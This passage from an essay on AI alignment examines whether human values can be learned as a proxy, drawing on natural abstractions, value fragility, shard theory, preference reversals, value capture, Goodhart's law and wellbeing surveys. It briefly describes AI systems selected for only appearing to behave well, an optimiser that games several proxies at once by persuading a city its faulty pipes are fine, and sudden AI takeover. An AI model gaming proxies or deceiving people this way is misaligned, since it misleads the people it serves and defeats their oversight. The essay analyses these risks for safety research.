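Wentworth put the chance that networks end up with a simple representation of human values at about 70%, and the chance that training then latches on to it at 10 to 20%. He gave this path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps 5% in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was that people would keep whichever systems seemed to behave well, and so select for the appearance of good behavior.

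One commenter thought the approach was less likely to work. A network that learns to predict people will also learn a concept of what people say about values, and probably a separate one for each group that talks about them. If the proxy comes from what people say, one of these concepts will usually fit it better than the concept of values does. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected the approach to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

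### Values, or only their inputs

The hypothesis could apply to values themselves or only to the things people value. Wentworth says nearly everyone he has talked to about *Alignment By Default* missed this distinction. He is confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people, not arbitrary collections of atoms. He is much less confident that values themselves are, because cultures differ far more over values than over what counts as a tree.

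The readers' mistake is partly understandable, because the essay describes human values as one part of the information in the concept of a human, comparable to the branching pattern of a tree, and its 70% figure is explicitly for a simple representation of values. Wentworth later said that the figure was for the hypothesis and the claim about inputs together, and raised it to at least 85%.

Even if the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, that isn't enough for a proxy to track what people value. A Somerville resident and her mayor can mean exactly the same thing by "rat" and "rent" and still disagree about how much extra rent getting rid of the rats is worth. Shared concepts would still help a good deal, because they could supply the list of features that Abbeel and Ng's method requires. But they wouldn't determine how many of those features the value function depends on, or how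 it weighs them.

An intermediate claim might be enough, namely that the value function has a short description once the concepts are available. One reviewer of the essay defended a version of this. If values are simpler to state in a network's learned concepts than in raw data, the network needs fewer examples of what people want, though it will always need some.

Even if human values are natural abstractions, they could still form a very long list of attributes. Specifying every molecule in a litre of air takes about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ numbers. A summary with a million numbers would be vastly smaller, but still long. Wentworth suggests that the DNA sequence common to many similar trees could be a natural abstraction, since it helps to predict trees far away, and that sequence is much too long for anyone to hold in mind.

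### How many concepts there are to choose from

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed Wentworth's programme and separated claims that people tend to conflate. One is that the set of abstractions is roughly discrete. In their example, the speed and temperature of a turning gear are both redundant, meaning that they are easy to estimate from any patch of the gear. But so is any mixture of the two, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. Redundancy therefore can't explain why a mind would track speed and temperature instead of one of these mixtures.

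Wentworth answers with an analogy to clustering, where an algorithm sorts scattered points into groups. One algorithm may find six clusters where another finds three, and the edges may differ slightly, but there is no continuous range of groupings in between. He also notes that people can learn a word from a few examples, which would be very hard if every concept had countless near-copies.

That is reasonable evidence for words like "tree". But the theorem about natural latents shows only that two natural latents contain the same information, which isn't enough to determine how many attributes there are, or which. For example, speed and temperature contain the same information as two different mixtures of them. Likewise, if we found a natural latent for human values, the theorem couldn't show whether people care about health and freedom or about two blends of health and freedom.

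Alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has argued that there may be too many natural abstractions close to human values for the idea to be useful. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural when efficient learning algorithms favour it more strongly and when most efficient models of the world represent it more simply. AI systems would tend to use the most natural candidate, so the number of other candidates wouldn't matter.

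The reply's author then guesses that the most natural candidate is a minimal model of what is common to different accounts of the values well-informed people would want a powerful AI to pursue, rather than those values themselves. A commenter objected that this grants Steiner's point, since the AI would learn something other than the values people want it to have. The reply's author thought the minimal model would be safe to optimise, but gave no argument for this. One reason to doubt it is that the model drops anything that only some of the accounts include, which makes it a subset proxy.

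John Maxwell, commenting on one of Wentworth's posts, accepted that low-dimensional summaries work across the natural sciences but called the social sciences a notable exception. That matters because values are closer to what the social sciences study than to gases or gears. Another commenter argued that a concept can be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree plausibly meets that condition, but the concept of justice probably depends heavily on people's social instincts, and therefore on the accidents of evolution.

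Wentworth replied that values and circumstances affect which concepts people use, but not which are available. Someone from a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but would acquire it quickly after a snowfall. The reply works well for snow, which people can see, but it is harder to say what someone would have to see to acquire another culture's concept of justice.

Traditional Polynesian navigation complicates the argument on both sides. A commenter described how navigators follow a voyage by imagining a reference island and tracking its position against the stars. The island need not exist, but some Western anthropologists thought it was a refuge in case of trouble. The navigators and anthropologists explained the same sea and stars with different latent variables, and translation was difficult. But the anthropologists eventually understood the method, and the natural abstraction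 hypothesis requires that they could.

Wentworth had hoped to prove that abstractions lead to a convenient family of probability distributions, but he told Chan and colleagues that his proof was wrong and that the claim was 80% likely to be false. The later theorem about natural latents doesn't depend on that claim.

### Whether networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell think that different learning systems usually converge on similar concepts. They cite the human concepts that researchers find inside neural networks, the success of merging separately trained networks, and work by Huh and colleagues on the similarity between different networks' internal representations. Chan and colleagues found the evidence more mixed. Image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But Li and colleagues found features that some networks had and others lacked,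 and McCoy, Min and Linzen found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks with the same architecture on the same data in the same order, and the networks still learned different representations.

Networks that do agree may do so because they learn from the same human material. Maxwell pointed out that a network trained to predict English captions for pictures has to learn the concepts of English. Its concept of a tree may therefore reflect what English speakers bother to name. This worry is greater for values, because almost everything a language model can learn about fairness comes from what people have written about it.

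AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet researchers have found human chess concepts in it. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond only to stimuli at particular orientations, though other features of the visual system appear in some species and not in others. These findings support the idea that different systems develop similar features for vision and for a game with fixed rules, but neither case involves a value such as fairness.

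A defender can reply that the cause of the agreement doesn't matter in practice, because people will keep training AI systems on human writing. That seems right, but networks that agree because they were trained on the same writing will also share its mistakes, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about what is good for anyone.

### What redundancy predicts for proxies

If people's values are a natural latent over the traces they leave, such as survey answers, votes, purchases and ratings, then any large batch of those traces should yield nearly the same estimate of what people value. A proxy built from Somerville's happiness surveys and another built from its residents' spending should rank most plans for the city alike, even though nobody designed them to agree. The errors that remain after accounting for the shared estimate should be unrelated. If both proxies still favoured parks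 more than the estimate could explain, the estimate would be missing something. If only the inputs to people's values are natural, such as the number of rats or the rise in rents, the proxies could agree on those inputs and still rank the plans differently.

The proxies could also agree because the latent variable they all recover is what residents believe about the city, instead of how good the city is for them. *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's choices depend only on their own estimates of the things they care about. A resident who doesn't know there is lead in her water pipes will fill in surveys, vote and shop as though there were none.

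The prediction holds only while nobody acts on the proxies. The two batches of thermometers in the bath agree because the same water warms them. If someone holds a match under one batch to raise its reading, the two will disagree, which will reveal the tampering. Researchers have tried a similar check with several reward models, networks that learn to predict human ratings. The check would fail against an optimiser that could raise all the proxies at once, for instance by persuading the whole city that its faulty pipes are fine.

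## The case that values are many and depend on context

Even if people and AI systems share all their concepts, people may care about many of them. Pluralists think they do, and that these values can't be reduced to one another. Contextualists deny that there is a fixed list of values. They think that what counts as a reason changes with the situation, so the same feature can make one act better and another worse. People often defend both positions, but a proxy would fail differently depending on which is true.

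### Many values with no common unit

Pluralists in philosophy hold that there is more than one basic value, while monists think that everything good comes down to a single quantity, such as pleasure. In 1930 W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, returning favours and not harming others, and argued that none of them follows from the rest. Isaiah Berlin later argued that liberty and equality are both worth having for their own sake, and that more of one sometimes means less of the other.

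Pluralists often cite regret as evidence that values are many. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her sick father. If both options were only amounts of one quantity, she could take the larger and miss nothing, like someone who picks a twenty-dollar note over a ten. But she will probably feel a loss whichever she picks, even if she is sure she chose well. A monist can reply that pleasure may be the only good and still come from different sources, so the woman can miss the particular pleasure of her father's company. This reply is fair, and it leaves regret as weak evidence for pluralism.

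Two psychologists, Walasek and Brown (2023), argue that people have no universal scale on which to compare everything. A person compares options only with respect to some "covering value", which depends on her goals and her current state. If several of these matter to her at once, combining them can go wrong. Suppose that she ranks three flats by three standards:

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
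|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Commute | B | C | A |
| Light | C | A | B |

Two of the three standards rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so following the majority gives her no consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. No rule that merges every possible set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking can always rank one option above another whenever all the standards do, compare two options only by how the standards rank those two, and keep a single standard from dictating the result. Walasek and Brown infer that lacking a universal scale severely limits how rational a person's decisions can be.

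Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which leave out how far apart the options are. If the woman could tell that A's lower rent matters twice as much to her as C's extra light, she could rank the options without going in a circle. But that judgement needs a common unit for rent and light, and the two sides disagree about whether people have one. If people don't have one, they don't have a value function in the strict sense, because a value function puts every state of the world on one scale.

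### Yudkowsky's missing boredom

The version of pluralism that most AI researchers know adds that leaving out a single value can be fatal. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third values everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be.

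Creatures that try new things learn more, but Yudkowsky argues that learning requires much less novelty than people want, so an intelligent mind need not get bored. A diner with a thousand evenings left in a city with fifty restaurants benefits from trying unfamiliar places early on, since she can return to a good one many times. Once she knows all fifty, she would get the most good food by eating at the best one every remaining evening, which most people would hate. Yudkowsky thinks people evolved to want novelty for its own sake because seeking it was useful, and he sees no reason why other minds should share that desire.

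His example is less clearly about a list of values than it looks. Suppose a proxy scores a life by adding up the quality $v$ of each experience $e_t$ in it:

$$V = \sum_t v(e_t).$$

The best life by this measure repeats whichever experience has the highest $v$, no matter how many attributes go into $v$. Accounting for boredom requires letting the value of an experience depend on earlier ones. A pluralist can do this by adding variety as an attribute of the whole life, while a contextualist can point out that the same dinner is good on the first evening and bad on the hundredth.

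### How fragile value is

Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, doubts that a small error in specifying human values would mean losing everything people value. In the usual examples, somebody writes down what people value and forgets one thing entirely. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A machine that learned from examples would get faces slightly wrong but would rarely leave out a whole feature, and she guesses that learned values would be similar. She was right about faces, since image generators now draw them convincingly, including the nostrils.

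A commenter on Grace's post suggested a harder test: find the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and check whether it looks like a cat. The commenter quoted research finding that a search for the image that most strongly activates part of a network usually produces one full of noise and nonsensical patterns. Such a search looks for an extreme example, whereas a generator mostly produces typical examples of what it learned. Grace's analogy is therefore good evidence that a learned proxy won't omit anything obvious, but it gives little reason to think the proxy will stay accurate under strong optimisation pressure.

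Grace also thinks the argument assumes a sudden takeover by an AI whose values never change afterwards. If AI systems instead become a large part of the world while people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. She notes that the world already contains corporations and political processes that don't share broad human values, and that laws and social pressure partly hold them in check. She thinks even permanent errors might leave a wonderful future, though not the best one. Another commenter objected that today's powerful actors, such as governments that have failed to eliminate dissent, are limited mainly by rivals of similar strength, so their example doesn't reveal much about an actor stronger than most of the others combined.

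John Wentworth raised a different problem. He argued that Grace's question assumes a measure of how far a description is from the truth. Two accounts of value that look nearly identical to a person could be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, and the reverse could also happen. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that machine learning seems good at learning such distances. Wentworth answered that a system can predict images well without learning which images people find similar, and that nobody could check whether it had learned the human measure for values. They eventually found that they were answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth wanted to know what an engineer could verify beforehand.

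A review of Grace's post treats fragility as a kind of sensitivity to make the dispute more precise. This requires specifying both what is changed, such as an AI's goal, and how that goal then affects the world. The same flawed goal might ruin everything if a relentless maximiser pursues it but do little harm if the AI is a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better ordinary options instead of searching for the best one. Two people can therefore agree about human values but disagree about whether they are fragile, because they expect different kinds of AI.

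Wentworth preferred to leave the dynamics out and ask which changes to a value function leave its best states nearly as good as before. Part of the answer is that if a proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the value function in every possible state, maximising it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of value, because it can overrate the state it ranks highest by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best state by at most $\varepsilon$. Maximising a proxy can therefore lose a lot of value only if the proxy is badly wrong in some state and the optimiser reaches such a state.

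He also sketched a toy model. Near the best state $w^*$, the value of a slightly different state $w$ is roughly

$$u(w) \approx u(w^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2,$$

where $d_i$ is how far the world has moved in direction $i$, and $\kappa_i$ is how sharply the person minds. Suppose that $\kappa$ is 100 for the oxygen in the air and 0.01 for the colour of the lamp posts. Moving one unit then costs 50 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Value is fragile against errors that change the air and robust against errors that change the lamp posts. Wentworth warned that the model has many problems. One of them is that it covers only small moves away from a state that is already ideal, and Yudkowsky's futures are very far from ideal.

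The reviewer defended a modest version of Yudkowsky's claim with an example about fruit. If someone must commit now to eating either an apple or a banana, and only one is any good but she doesn't know which, the most she can guarantee herself is half the available value on average, by tossing a coin. No policy serves every goal at once, so a good future needs something that steers towards human values in particular. The stronger claim that a future without such steering would contain almost nothing of worth needs a further premise. The reviewer suggested that a decent world takes resources, and that most other goals are better served by using those resources for something else.

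### Fragility between people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this reasoning also applies between humans. Suppose one neighbour thinks a good life is a happy one, and another thinks it is one in which people get what they want. They can vote for the same schools and parks all their lives, because happiness and getting what one wants mostly go together. But if the first neighbour could rearrange the whole universe, she might fill it with blissful minds that want almost nothing, and the second would see very little value in it.

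This could be a warning about powerful people, or a sign that the fragility argument proves too much. Carlsmith separates two claims the argument depends on: that slightly different values lead to very different futures, and that people whose values differ now would still disagree after long enough reflection. Either might be false. He also lists exceptions. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering would be fairly content with a universe full of paperclips, and so would someone who wants only a single paperclip and gets it.

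Another exception is an agent that cares a little about what others want, but this protects their values only if each extra unit of resources is worth less to the agent than the last. Suppose the first neighbour controls everything and gives her own aims a weight of 99% and the second neighbour's a weight of 1%. If the value of resources to each of them grows logarithmically, she does best to hand over exactly 1%, which is a lot when the total is the whole universe. If every extra unit is worth as much as the last, she hands over nothing, because each unit does more good by her standards when she keeps it.

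### Shards

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory. Turner had argued that genes supply only crude rewards, and shard theory describes what a brain builds from them. It drops the assumption, so far shared by pluralists and their critics, that a person has the same list of values in every situation.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the AI research centre where Turner worked, uses the example of friendship. Someone decides to spend an evening with a friend and tells a joke. The friend smiles, which activates her reward system. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, making them more likely in similar situations. After many such evenings she has a friendship shard, an influence on her decisions that is active in some contexts and not others. *Shard Theory*, a later assessment of the idea as an account of humans, retells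 Pope and Turner's story about a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and eventually to model where it might be.

According to the theory, active shards in effect bid for plans. The juice shard supports plans that would lead to juice, the friendship shard supports other plans, and the brain settles on a plan that integrates the bids. Suppose a Somerville resident always gives money to a homeless man when she passes him, but votes against a shelter on her street. Seeing his face activates one set of shards, and reading the ballot paper activates another. A proxy fitted to how she treats the man would mispredict her vote. The theory's only answer to what she really values is how her shards would settle the matter if they were all active at once.

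Shard theory seems to me to describe roughly how people behave, and the idea that shards bid for control of behaviour has some support from biology. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, different brain regions each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid through. But the resemblance suggests that much of what is right in shard theory was already known under other names. Pope and Turner's account also has no formula for how strongly a shard bids in a given context, so it can predict few decisions in advance, though it can explain nearly any of them afterwards.

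### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have clearer evidence that context matters. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) report three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Each student first chose between paired bets, one more likely to win and the other with a bigger prize. Later he priced each bet separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic varied whether students named selling or buying prices, and whether they played for real or received an hourly wage.

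Students who had chosen the likelier bet often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. To see why this is strange, suppose the likelier bet has a 90% chance of paying 10 dollars and the long shot has a 30% chance of paying 30 dollars, so both are worth 9 dollars on average. A student prefers the likelier bet but prices it at 8 dollars and the long shot at 11. If he already holds the long shot, a trader could swap it for the likelier bet, buy that bet back for 8 dollars, and then sell him the long shot for 11. The student would end up with the bet he started with and 3 dollars less.

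Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, evidently not far enough, so a big prize leads to a higher price. When people choose between two bets, they have no such obvious starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. Carelessness would produce reversals in both directions, but this explanation predicts them mainly in the direction the two describe.

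In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino with experienced gamblers who played for real money. The reversals appeared there too, even for bets that lose money on average, so they are not limited to students with little at stake.

Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever method the question suggests, instead of recalling one they already had. A pluralist or a monist could reply that the student who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other does have a fixed preference, and that naming prices is a biased way to measure it. They would need a reason besides convenience to trust his choices over his prices. A stronger reply is that the two bets in each pair were worth about the same on average. No one would reverse their preference between receiving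 10 dollars and breaking an arm. The experiments show that people construct preferences between options that are nearly tied, but leave open how far this applies to options that differ greatly.

### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more general claim, known as particularism, that whether a fact is a reason for something can depend on context. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. If I then learn that you stole it from a library, my having borrowed it from you is no longer a reason to return it to you. Dancy thinks the reason has gone, not that a stronger one outweighs it. A fact can even count against what it normally supports. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

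Context dependence conflicts with any proxy like the reward in Abbeel and Ng's model of driving, because each weight in that reward keeps the same sign everywhere. If any two attributes can affect each other's weight, a list of 20 attributes needs another 190 numbers, one for each pair. If any combination can matter, the total is more than a million. Pluralism alone doesn't require these extra numbers, because someone could care about 20 separate things and add them up.

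Dancy's critics answer that a better principle, such as returning borrowed things to whoever has a right to them, would remove the exception. Plato already had a counterexample, a man who lends a weapon, goes mad and wants it back. The critics can add a clause about madness, but the next case would presumably need another. Neither they nor Dancy have proved whether the list of clauses ever ends.

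I think Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make a stronger argument against him. People learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of cases, then apply them to new ones and mostly agree with one another. They couldn't do this if the cases followed no pattern. Particularists can reply that people recognise patterns they can't state, as they do with faces. If this reply is correct, no short written rule can capture human values, but a large model that learns from examples might still do well if the examples cover the situations in which people will use it.

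### Value capture

Dancy, like Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes how a situation can change what someone prefers at a given moment. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more lasting change, which he calls value capture. It happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she comes to reason mainly from that version. His examples include step counts on a fitness tracker, likes on Twitter, citation rates and grade averages.

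Suppose a man walks by the river every evening because he likes the herons and often meets a neighbour there. Then he buys a fitness tracker. He tends to stop and talk at a bench by the river, which lowers his step count, so he starts walking round a car park instead. Nguyen thinks people come to follow numbers in this way because numbers are easy to reason with and to justify to others. The man can tell anyone that he walked 12,000 steps, but it is harder to explain what was good about seeing the herons.

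Under Goodhart's law, the man would still want what he wanted before, but his step count would stop tracking it. Under value capture, he comes to want the steps themselves. This narrows the gap between the proxy and his value function, so the tracker succeeds by that standard. Nguyen objects that the man's old values fitted his own life and kept changing in response to it, while the new ones come ready-made from a company that doesn't know his circumstances and has its own interests.

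This objection depends on how the change came about. A man with a heart condition may decide to count steps because vague intentions to exercise haven't worked. He has chosen the proxy deliberately, still judges it by his broader values, and can stop counting when it no longer helps. Nguyen's examples also show that capture is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it is common, since plenty of people count their steps and still enjoy the herons on their walks.

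### A gap between models

Value capture makes it unclear whether to judge a proxy by what a person wanted before it was introduced or by what she wants now. Charlie Steiner goes further in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts, and argues that people don't have the true values that the usual account of Goodhart's law compares a proxy with.

Steiner's reason is that a person is a physical system, and inferring her values from it requires deciding what counts as part of her, which of her inconsistent statements to take seriously, and how to extend her choices to situations she has never met. Different reasonable decisions lead to different value functions that can all fit her behaviour. He thinks that even complete knowledge of her brain would leave several acceptable answers.

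Most researchers who train AI systems on human values don't spell out these decisions. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They argue that this can reduce complicated, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options, though their count can't show that relying on preferences is wrong. Lichtenstein and Slovic's result is a more direct concern, because it suggests that people might rank answers differently when they pick the better of two than when they score each one separately.

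Steiner proposes redefining the gap as the distance between one reasonable model of a person's values and the others, rather than between a proxy and the true values. The models mostly agree in ordinary life, but optimising hard for any one of them tends to push the world into states where they disagree.

He illustrates this with food. Suppose an AI has ten models that score meals by how much somebody would like them. Nine of them give an unusual meal a 2, and the last gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, far above an ordinary meal that all ten models score at 8. If one of the models were true and the AI didn't know which, averaging would be the right way to handle the uncertainty, and the AI should serve the unusual meal. If none of them is uniquely true, the AI doesn't have to average. It can give more weight to the pessimistic models and serve the ordinary meal, which is what most people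 would want.

In *Goodhart*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner describes what counts as failure on this view. An AI might model people in a way they object to, settle conflicts between models in a way they dislike, or push the world into states where the idea of human preferences no longer makes sense. He doesn't believe those states hold some indescribable paradise. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem, but he thinks his account makes it more approachable because it involves comparing models with each other instead of with true values that nobody knows.

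One commenter objected that Steiner's list of decisions shows only that values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. The commenter added that Goodhart's law causes problems even in the best case, where true values exist, so giving up the idea of true values doesn't remove those problems. Another commenter pointed out that an AI can't always stay in familiar situations, because the future will differ from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technology.

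I think value capture is a harder problem for Steiner than either of these. Models fitted to the man in the car park will all infer that he wants more steps. Their agreement would hide the capture unless some weighted his earlier life or his views about how he wants to change. Steiner wants an AI to learn such views, which he calls meta-preferences, and he accepts that using people's preferences to decide how to interpret their preferences is circular. But a metric that can change what someone wants can presumably also change how he wants others to interpret him.

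### Omission and transfer

If values are many but fixed, a proxy should fail because of what it leaves out. A proxy that includes only some of the valued attributes can work well until optimisation breaks the correlation between those attributes and the ones it omits. In some theorems, an omitted attribute then falls as low as it can go. The result should resemble the futures Yudkowsky describes, which are excellent by every measure in the proxy but terrible in some respect that anyone would notice. Adding the missing attribute should fix that failure, although another may follow.

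If values depend on context, a proxy fitted in one setting should do badly in another even when nobody optimises for it. Suppose someone fits a model to how Somerville residents judge frankness between friends, then uses it only to predict how the same residents judge frankness at a funeral. The model should get many answers wrong, because frankness at a funeral often counts against a remark instead of for it.

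However, a proxy can transfer poorly even if pluralism is true. A proxy fitted where everyone has clean water gives it no weight, so it can fail in a city with dirty water even if people in both places want the same things. To test whether pluralism or contextualism better explains a failure, a researcher could add the missing attribute and fit one set of weights to both settings together. If this predicts people's judgements about as well as separate weights for each setting, pluralism explains the failure. If frankness still needs a positive weight among friends and a negative one at funerals, contextualism is the better explanation, unless a pluralist can name an attribute, perhaps tact, that accounts for the change in sign.

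## What wellbeing research finds: one general factor, many separate wants

Psychologists who ask people how different parts of their lives are going find that the answers tend to rise and fall together. Nearly all the questions load on a general factor, a single latent variable that looks like overall happiness. Economists who ask people which improvements to their lives they would choose find that people want many things, several of them more than life satisfaction. These findings don't conflict, because people who have more of one good thing can tend to have more of the others and still value each separately when they have to choose between them.

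### Six factors and one above them

*The structure of well-being* (Bjørndal, Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 17,417 Norwegian adults to 37 questions. Five were the statements of the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Others asked whether people had been thinking clearly, how much control they had over their lives, how happy they were with their friends and how worried they had felt in the past week. The questions came from several scales based on different theories, so a general factor in the answers would be more informative than one in a scale whose makers had chosen questions that share one.

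Bjørndal and colleagues first used three rules to choose how many factors to keep. One keeps factors up to the point after which each further factor explains much less than the last. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more than the matching factor in random data of the same size. The third rule removes factors one at a time and stops when the questions have as little as possible left in common. It gave six factors, and parallel analysis gave ten. In a sample this large, even a minor factor stands out from chance, so ten may be too many. But the choice of six was partly a judgement, because they compared solutions with six to ten factors and kept the one that was easiest to interpret.

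They then analysed the correlations between the six factors in the same way. All three rules supported a single factor above the six. They call it the h-factor, for happiness.

| Factor | What a typical question asks about | Loading on the h-factor |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Whether life is close to one's ideal | 0.89 |
| Well-functioning | Thinking clearly | 0.83 |
| Positive activation | Enthusiasm for what one is doing | 0.82 |
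| Social | Supportive relationships | 0.75 |
| Absence of negative affect | Not feeling worried | 0.72 |
| Autonomy | Control over what happens in life | 0.67 |

The squared loadings average 0.61, so the h-factor accounts for about 61% of the variation in the six factors. Together, the six factors explain on average 56% of the variation in people's answers, and the rest is specific to single questions. The h-factor alone explains a little over a third of the variation in answers, based on a calculation from the published loadings for each question. Someone who knew only a Norwegian's overall happiness could predict her answer to a typical question better than by guessing the average, but not very well.

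The same structure fitted a separate sample of 2,125 people in Hallingdal, a Norwegian district, who had answered a similar survey a year earlier. One fit index, which should exceed 0.95 and can't go above 1, was 0.987. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the first sample, which answered during Norway's first pandemic lockdown. But Bjørndal and colleagues tested only the structure they had already chosen, so the good fit doesn't show that six factors are better than eight or ten.

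They also studied 1,987 twins, using somewhat different questions. Identical twins resembled each other more than other twins did on every part of wellbeing, and the estimated heritability of the general factor was 40%. However, a model in which all the influences that the parts share act through one wellbeing factor fitted worse than one without that restriction. This is a reason for caution about treating the factor as a cause.

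Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025) reviewed fifty years of research on measuring wellbeing in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*. They cite a count of 99 questionnaires covering 196 supposedly different kinds of wellbeing, and propose arranging them all in levels under one h-factor. In six samples from earlier studies, a single-factor model fitted reasonably well by their standards, though the index that should exceed 0.95 was only 0.88 in one European sample. Splitting wellbeing into several factors improved the fit every time, but they doubt that the improvement always justified the extra factors. In the largest sample, with 7,617 people, the different kinds of wellbeing had nearly the same correlations with outside measures, differing by 0.07 on average.

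They also rely on studies that use bifactor models, in which every question loads directly on the general factor and can also load on a specific factor, such as social wellbeing, that is independent of the general one. This lets researchers check whether the general factor shrinks when specific factors can also explain the answers. In several studies it didn't. The largest covered 7,521 people and 14 characteristics, from vitality to self-esteem. After the general factor was accounted for, the remaining correlations between the characteristics averaged between 0.04 and 0.08.

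That is good evidence that people's reports of their own wellbeing vary along few statistical dimensions, at least in the rich Western countries where most of the data come from. It doesn't show that only a few things make people's lives go well. Disabato and colleagues define general wellbeing as "the experience of personally valued fulfillment within one's life". On that definition, two people can both score 80 when one finds fulfilment in her garden and the other in his congregation.

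### Samples where the general factor is weaker

The general factor was much less dominant in a South African sample. *Validity of the Mental Health Continuum* (Opperman, Potgieter and Daniel-Smit, 2025) analysed a 14-question survey of 308 young adults who speak Setswana at home. The questions include how often someone has felt happy, felt part of a community, or thought that society was improving. A one-factor model fitted badly. The best model was a bifactor model with four specific factors, because belonging to a community was largely separate from thinking well of society.

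In that model, the general factor explained 42% of the common variance, meaning the variance that all the factors explain together. With three specific factors instead of four, it explained 48%. Opperman and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same questionnaire in which the share was 63% in another South African sample and as high as 85% in Singapore. The loadings in the Norwegian study imply a share of roughly two-thirds, though for different questions. Common variance excludes variation peculiar to each question. The four factors explained 49% of all the variance in the Setswana speakers' answers, so the general factor accounts for only about a fifth of the total.

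Opperman and colleagues found the four factors and tested them on the same 308 people, which biases the test towards the four-factor model. The participants were aged 19 to 31 and mostly poor, so the contrast with Singapore could reflect age or income as much as culture. The study is a fair reason not to assume that a dominant general factor exists everywhere, but it can't show why the factor is weaker in this group.

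It is also unclear what the general factor measures. *Incorporating wellbeing into general factor models* (Chokhani, Lereya and Deighton, 2025) used a survey of 15,258 English pupils in their first year of secondary school. Its model has one general factor for emotional problems, bad conduct and lack of wellbeing, plus a specific factor for each, and it fitted well. Some of what looks like general wellbeing in other surveys may therefore be a general absence of distress, though wellbeing also has a part that low distress doesn't capture. A model with three correlated factors and no general one met the same standards of fit, but less comfortably. These results don't refute a general factor, but they suggest that what it measures depends on which other questions the survey includes.

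### What people would trade

Factor studies like these use people's ratings of their lives, but a rating doesn't measure how much someone would give up to raise it. To study that directly, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, started with a list of more than 2,000 aspects of wellbeing, which they had made as complete as possible, and estimated how much people value 126 of them.

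A respondent first rates three aspects of her life over the past year from 0 to 100. She then makes six choices between pairs of those aspects. For example, she might choose between her family's happiness rising from 58 to 62 and her traditions being honoured rising from 70 to 75. Each change is between 1 and 8 points and starts from the level she has just reported. About half the time both options are losses, and she has to pick the one she minds less. *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions, which tell her to assume that everything else in her life stays the same. She can also tick a box to say that a choice makes no sense, for example because the two aspects rise and fall together.

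From these choices, Benjamin and colleagues estimate marginal utility, which is how much a person gains from a small improvement in one aspect with the others held fixed. If $M_{ij}$ is person $i$'s marginal utility for aspect $j$, and the option on offer raises that aspect by $\Delta_j$ points, the option is worth about $M_{ij}\Delta_j$ to her. She should prefer it to a rise of $\Delta_k$ in aspect $k$ when

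$$M_{ij}\,\Delta_j > M_{ik}\,\Delta_k.$$

People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model gives each person a level of response error, $\sigma_i$, and treats the choice as a matter of probability:

$$P(\text{chooses } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln M_{ij} - \ln M_{ik} + \ln(\Delta_j/\Delta_k)}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 50% and large positive numbers into near certainty. Suppose a point of family happiness is worth three times as much to a woman as a point of having her traditions honoured. She can have 2 points of family happiness, worth 6, or 4 points of having her traditions honoured, worth 4. The natural logarithm of 6/4 is 0.41. If her $\sigma_i$ is 1, she picks family happiness about 66% of the time, and if she is more careful and her $\sigma_i$ is 0.25, she picks it about 95% of the time.

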